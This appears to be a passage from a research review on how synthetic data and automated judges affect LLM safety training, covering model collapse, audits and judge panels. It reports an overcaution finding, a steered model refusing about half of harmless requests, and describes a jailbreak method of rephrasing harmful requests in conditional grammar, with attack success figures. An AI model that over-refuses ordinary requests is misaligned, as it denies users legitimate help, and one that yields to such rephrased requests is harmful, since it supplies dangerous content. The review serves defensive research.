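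This argument, made by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in 2024, is the main reply to fears of inevitable collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* agrees that replacing data and accumulating it can have sharply different results, but notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain conditions. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes work in which collapse persisted despite a mix of real and synthetic data, or in which accumulation only delayed it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the problem also applies to repeated fine-tuning, and that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability. Accumulation clearly helps in simple cases, but it isn't guaranteed to prevent collapse in general.

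### How much of this applies to safety training

Safety training usually runs for one or a few rounds. In the Gaussian case, one round with 1,000 examples would lose 0.1% of the variance. Most pipelines also work from a written list of harms or principles, so the same topics return each round. A developer's successive models may form a longer chain, since each can write data for the next, but pretraining usually adds new human text.

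Small datasets can miss rare topics. If one generated request in 1,000 concerns shared family accounts, a random set of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing no such requests.

Filtering can reduce variety much faster than repeated sampling. Removing the most extreme 10% of a Gaussian, 5% from each end, cuts its variance by 38% in one round, about as much as the earlier example lost over 50 generations. Real answers vary in many ways at once, so these numbers don't carry over directly. But a judge that discards unusual answers, including safe ones, narrows the data in the same way. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* also cites work in which biased selection sped up collapse.

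### Evidence of narrow coverage

The clearest evidence that narrow safety data leads to unsafe output comes from changing the grammar of harmful requests. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 100 harmful requests, originally phrased as commands, in seven other grammatical forms. They tested 16 models and counted an attack as successful if any of ten tries worked. The conditional form (roughly, "If someone wanted to do this, how would they?") was the most effective in every model, raising the attack success rate by 15 to 71 percentage points over the plain command.

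The researchers examined three public post-training datasets and found them heavily skewed toward commands. Using more varied grammar in the training data lowered the worst-case attack success rate from 85% to 8% without reducing general ability. An experiment on Gemma 2 2B's internal features supports their explanation. Strengthening a feature associated with commands made the model refuse every harmful request it had previously answered, but it also made the model refuse about half or more of the harmless requests.

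This shows that narrow data can leave a large gap and that varied data can close much of it. Language models may not have caused the imbalance, since people also tend to phrase requests as commands. In one sense, synthetic data was part of the remedy, because a model can rewrite a request in many grammatical forms once someone knows that grammar matters.

Less varied wording isn't always harmful. Shen and colleagues measured phrase overlap and found that their disguised jailbreaks were less varied than the original requests, because the attacking model reused a set of strategies and terms. Training on those prompts still greatly lowered attack success. It probably matters more whether the examples cover the differences that affect a model's behaviour. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) found that protection against new attack styles varied considerably, which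 also suggests that counting examples or distinct words is a poor guide.

Evidence on languages is harder to interpret. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) tested requests involving coercive control of women in nine languages. When the user cited a past betrayal as the motive, the systems refused in 14% of cases in Chinese, 59% in English and 74% in Hebrew. A developer who tests only in English could miss the Chinese result. But the refusal rate was higher in Hebrew than in English, so a shortage of safety data in other languages can't be the whole explanation, and the gaps may have nothing to do with synthetic data.

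There seems to be little direct evidence that repeated refusal wording makes models less safe. The repetition could teach a model to associate safety with a stock phrase. A test of this would need to vary the wording while keeping the requests and the decisions about whether to refuse them the same.

### Human audits

Among the remedies, human checks of a random sample have the strongest support. *PowerBench* found its judge's failure through human checks of 60 answers. If 10% of the examples in a dataset contain a harm that the judge always misses, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% do, the sample needs 299 examples for the same chance.

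The sample should include answers that all the judges agree on. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, used human experts mainly to resolve disagreements between models, and acknowledges that this can miss errors the models share. It also advises against using the same models both to create and to validate reference labels.

Human reviewers also need to be free to question the criteria. In *IatroBench*, doctors who used the judge's rubric mostly agreed with the judge, which suggests that the rubric caused some of the blind spot. An audit should have several people label at least some of the sample, because reviewers can disagree with each other. In *CAREBench*, two parents gave the same verdict on 78% of the answers they both reviewed.

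Human labels can also correct an automated judge. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues weighted their three judges by comparing each one's scores with human labels, which gave Claude 70% of the weight and Gemini 5%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the weighted combination's agreement with people was 0.55, compared with 0.50 for equal weights and 0.52 between parents. Li and colleagues found that adjusting a judge's scores with a separate calibration set reduced its bias toward related students from 17.8 to 7.3 points, while changing the judge's instructions didn't reduce it.

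### Unrelated judges and mixed teachers

Using several judges should help if their mistakes differ. If three judges each miss 10% of harms, a majority vote misses 2.8% when their mistakes are independent and 10% when they are identical.

Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and that including accurate judges mattered more than including different families. In *PowerBench*, panels of three or five judges did no better than a single judge. Keeman and Keeman point out that averaging across judges keeps part of a lenient judge's bias. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

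A simpler precaution is to keep the judge used in training out of the final test. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained some models on GPT-5 mini's scores and evaluated them with Qwen3 32B, and did the reverse for the others. This makes it harder for a student to score well by learning one judge's quirks. Using a second judge takes almost no extra work, but it can't reveal harms that both judges miss.

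The evidence for mixing teachers is less direct. Li and colleagues found that leakage grew with the share of training data that came from the related model, so replacing some of that data should reduce the bias. A mixture can also dilute one teacher's habits, including any hidden traits. However, strong models share many mistakes, and when preference pairs come from a mixture of teachers, the student can learn to tell the writers apart. It is unclear how much mixing teachers reduces harms that every available model tends to miss.

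### Who writes the test prompts

If one model writes both the training requests and the test prompts, any topic it never generates will be missing from both. Prompts from people are a sensible safeguard, particularly those from real users or specialists in a kind of harm. Ansari and colleagues' 620 questions, for instance, were ones doctors had asked in practice.

Expert review of model-written prompts may be a workable compromise. A clinical psychologist who reviewed *CAREBench* prompts rated 73% of them very realistic and 88% very plausible, and the researchers revised the ones the psychologist flagged. But reviewers can correct a bad prompt more easily than they can notice a missing topic.

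An established benchmark can have gaps too. The 100 harmful requests that Klerings and colleagues started with were all commands, so the original test couldn't have revealed the weakness they found. A developer could check for such gaps by grading the same model on prompts from users, specialists and the generating model, and having people review a random sample of answers from each source.
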